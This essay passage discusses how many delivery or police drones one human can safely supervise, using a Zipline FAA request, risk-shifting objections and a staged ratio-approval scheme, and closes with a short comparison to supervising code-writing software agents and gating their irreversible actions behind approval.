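Having each person supervise several drones could greatly reduce staffing costs. Zipline wants FAA approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If each flight lasted 20 minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 12 hours, about 3,600 drones would be in the air at any moment. The company would need about 900 people on duty if each supervised four drones, 360 if each supervised ten, or 120 if each supervised 30. With one pilot per drone, the service would almost certainly be too expensive to run.

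Having each person supervise more drones may also be safer than a drone programme's alternatives. A police department that can send a second drone before the first runs out of battery can keep watching a dangerous scene. Automation can be more consistent than a tired pilot at routine jobs such as holding a route. These arguments support letting software do certain tasks, but they don't show that one person can deal with several drones when the software fails.

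Meehan objects that some applicants shift risk instead of reducing it. He told the conference that police agencies regularly ask for waivers that would protect officers by putting bystanders at risk. Assigning more drones to each person could also shift risk if a department saves a salary but people under the drones get help more slowly in an emergency. The department should count the risk to people on the ground separately from the benefit to its staff.

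Pilots also want strict standards as the sky gets more crowded. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, has called for rigorous safety standards for every operator, including drone operators, and penalties for those who break the rules. He was speaking about drones in general, so his comments aren't evidence against any particular number of drones per supervisor. Mark Askelson of the University of North Dakota says in the same article that congestion increases the need for traffic management and for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. If those systems work poorly, adding supervisors may help very little, because a person often can't react in time.

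A regulator could resolve part of this disagreement by approving a ratio in stages. A company might start with four drones per pilot in good weather and move to six only after meeting limits on late responses and unsafe landings. The approval should fall back to four if a software update makes the drones request help more often. It should also let the pilot delay launching a sixth drone if, for example, the first five are already having trouble in a storm.

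### Supervising software agents

Supervising software agents, such as programs that write and test code, is similar to supervising robots in several ways. Agents wait when they need a decision, and their supervisor has to rebuild her picture of each job when she switches to it. She may also approve a bad change because the last 20 were good. If an agent works alone for ten minutes and she needs five minutes to check the result, the fan-out formula gives three agents. If a faster agent finishes in five minutes and the check still takes five, the formula gives only two, so a person may be able to supervise fewer agents when they work faster. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake together, much as a fleet of identical cars can stop at the same dark traffic lights. The physical limits apply less, because an agent can usually pause without running out of battery or blocking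 a road, and its supervisor can often undo a change to a file. A leaked password or a payment to the wrong person is harder to undo, so an agent should wait for approval before taking steps that risk such mistakes. Researchers can use measures from the robot experiments, such as checking time, waiting time and missed errors, but the experiments' limits of four or eight machines shouldn't be applied to software agents without new tests.
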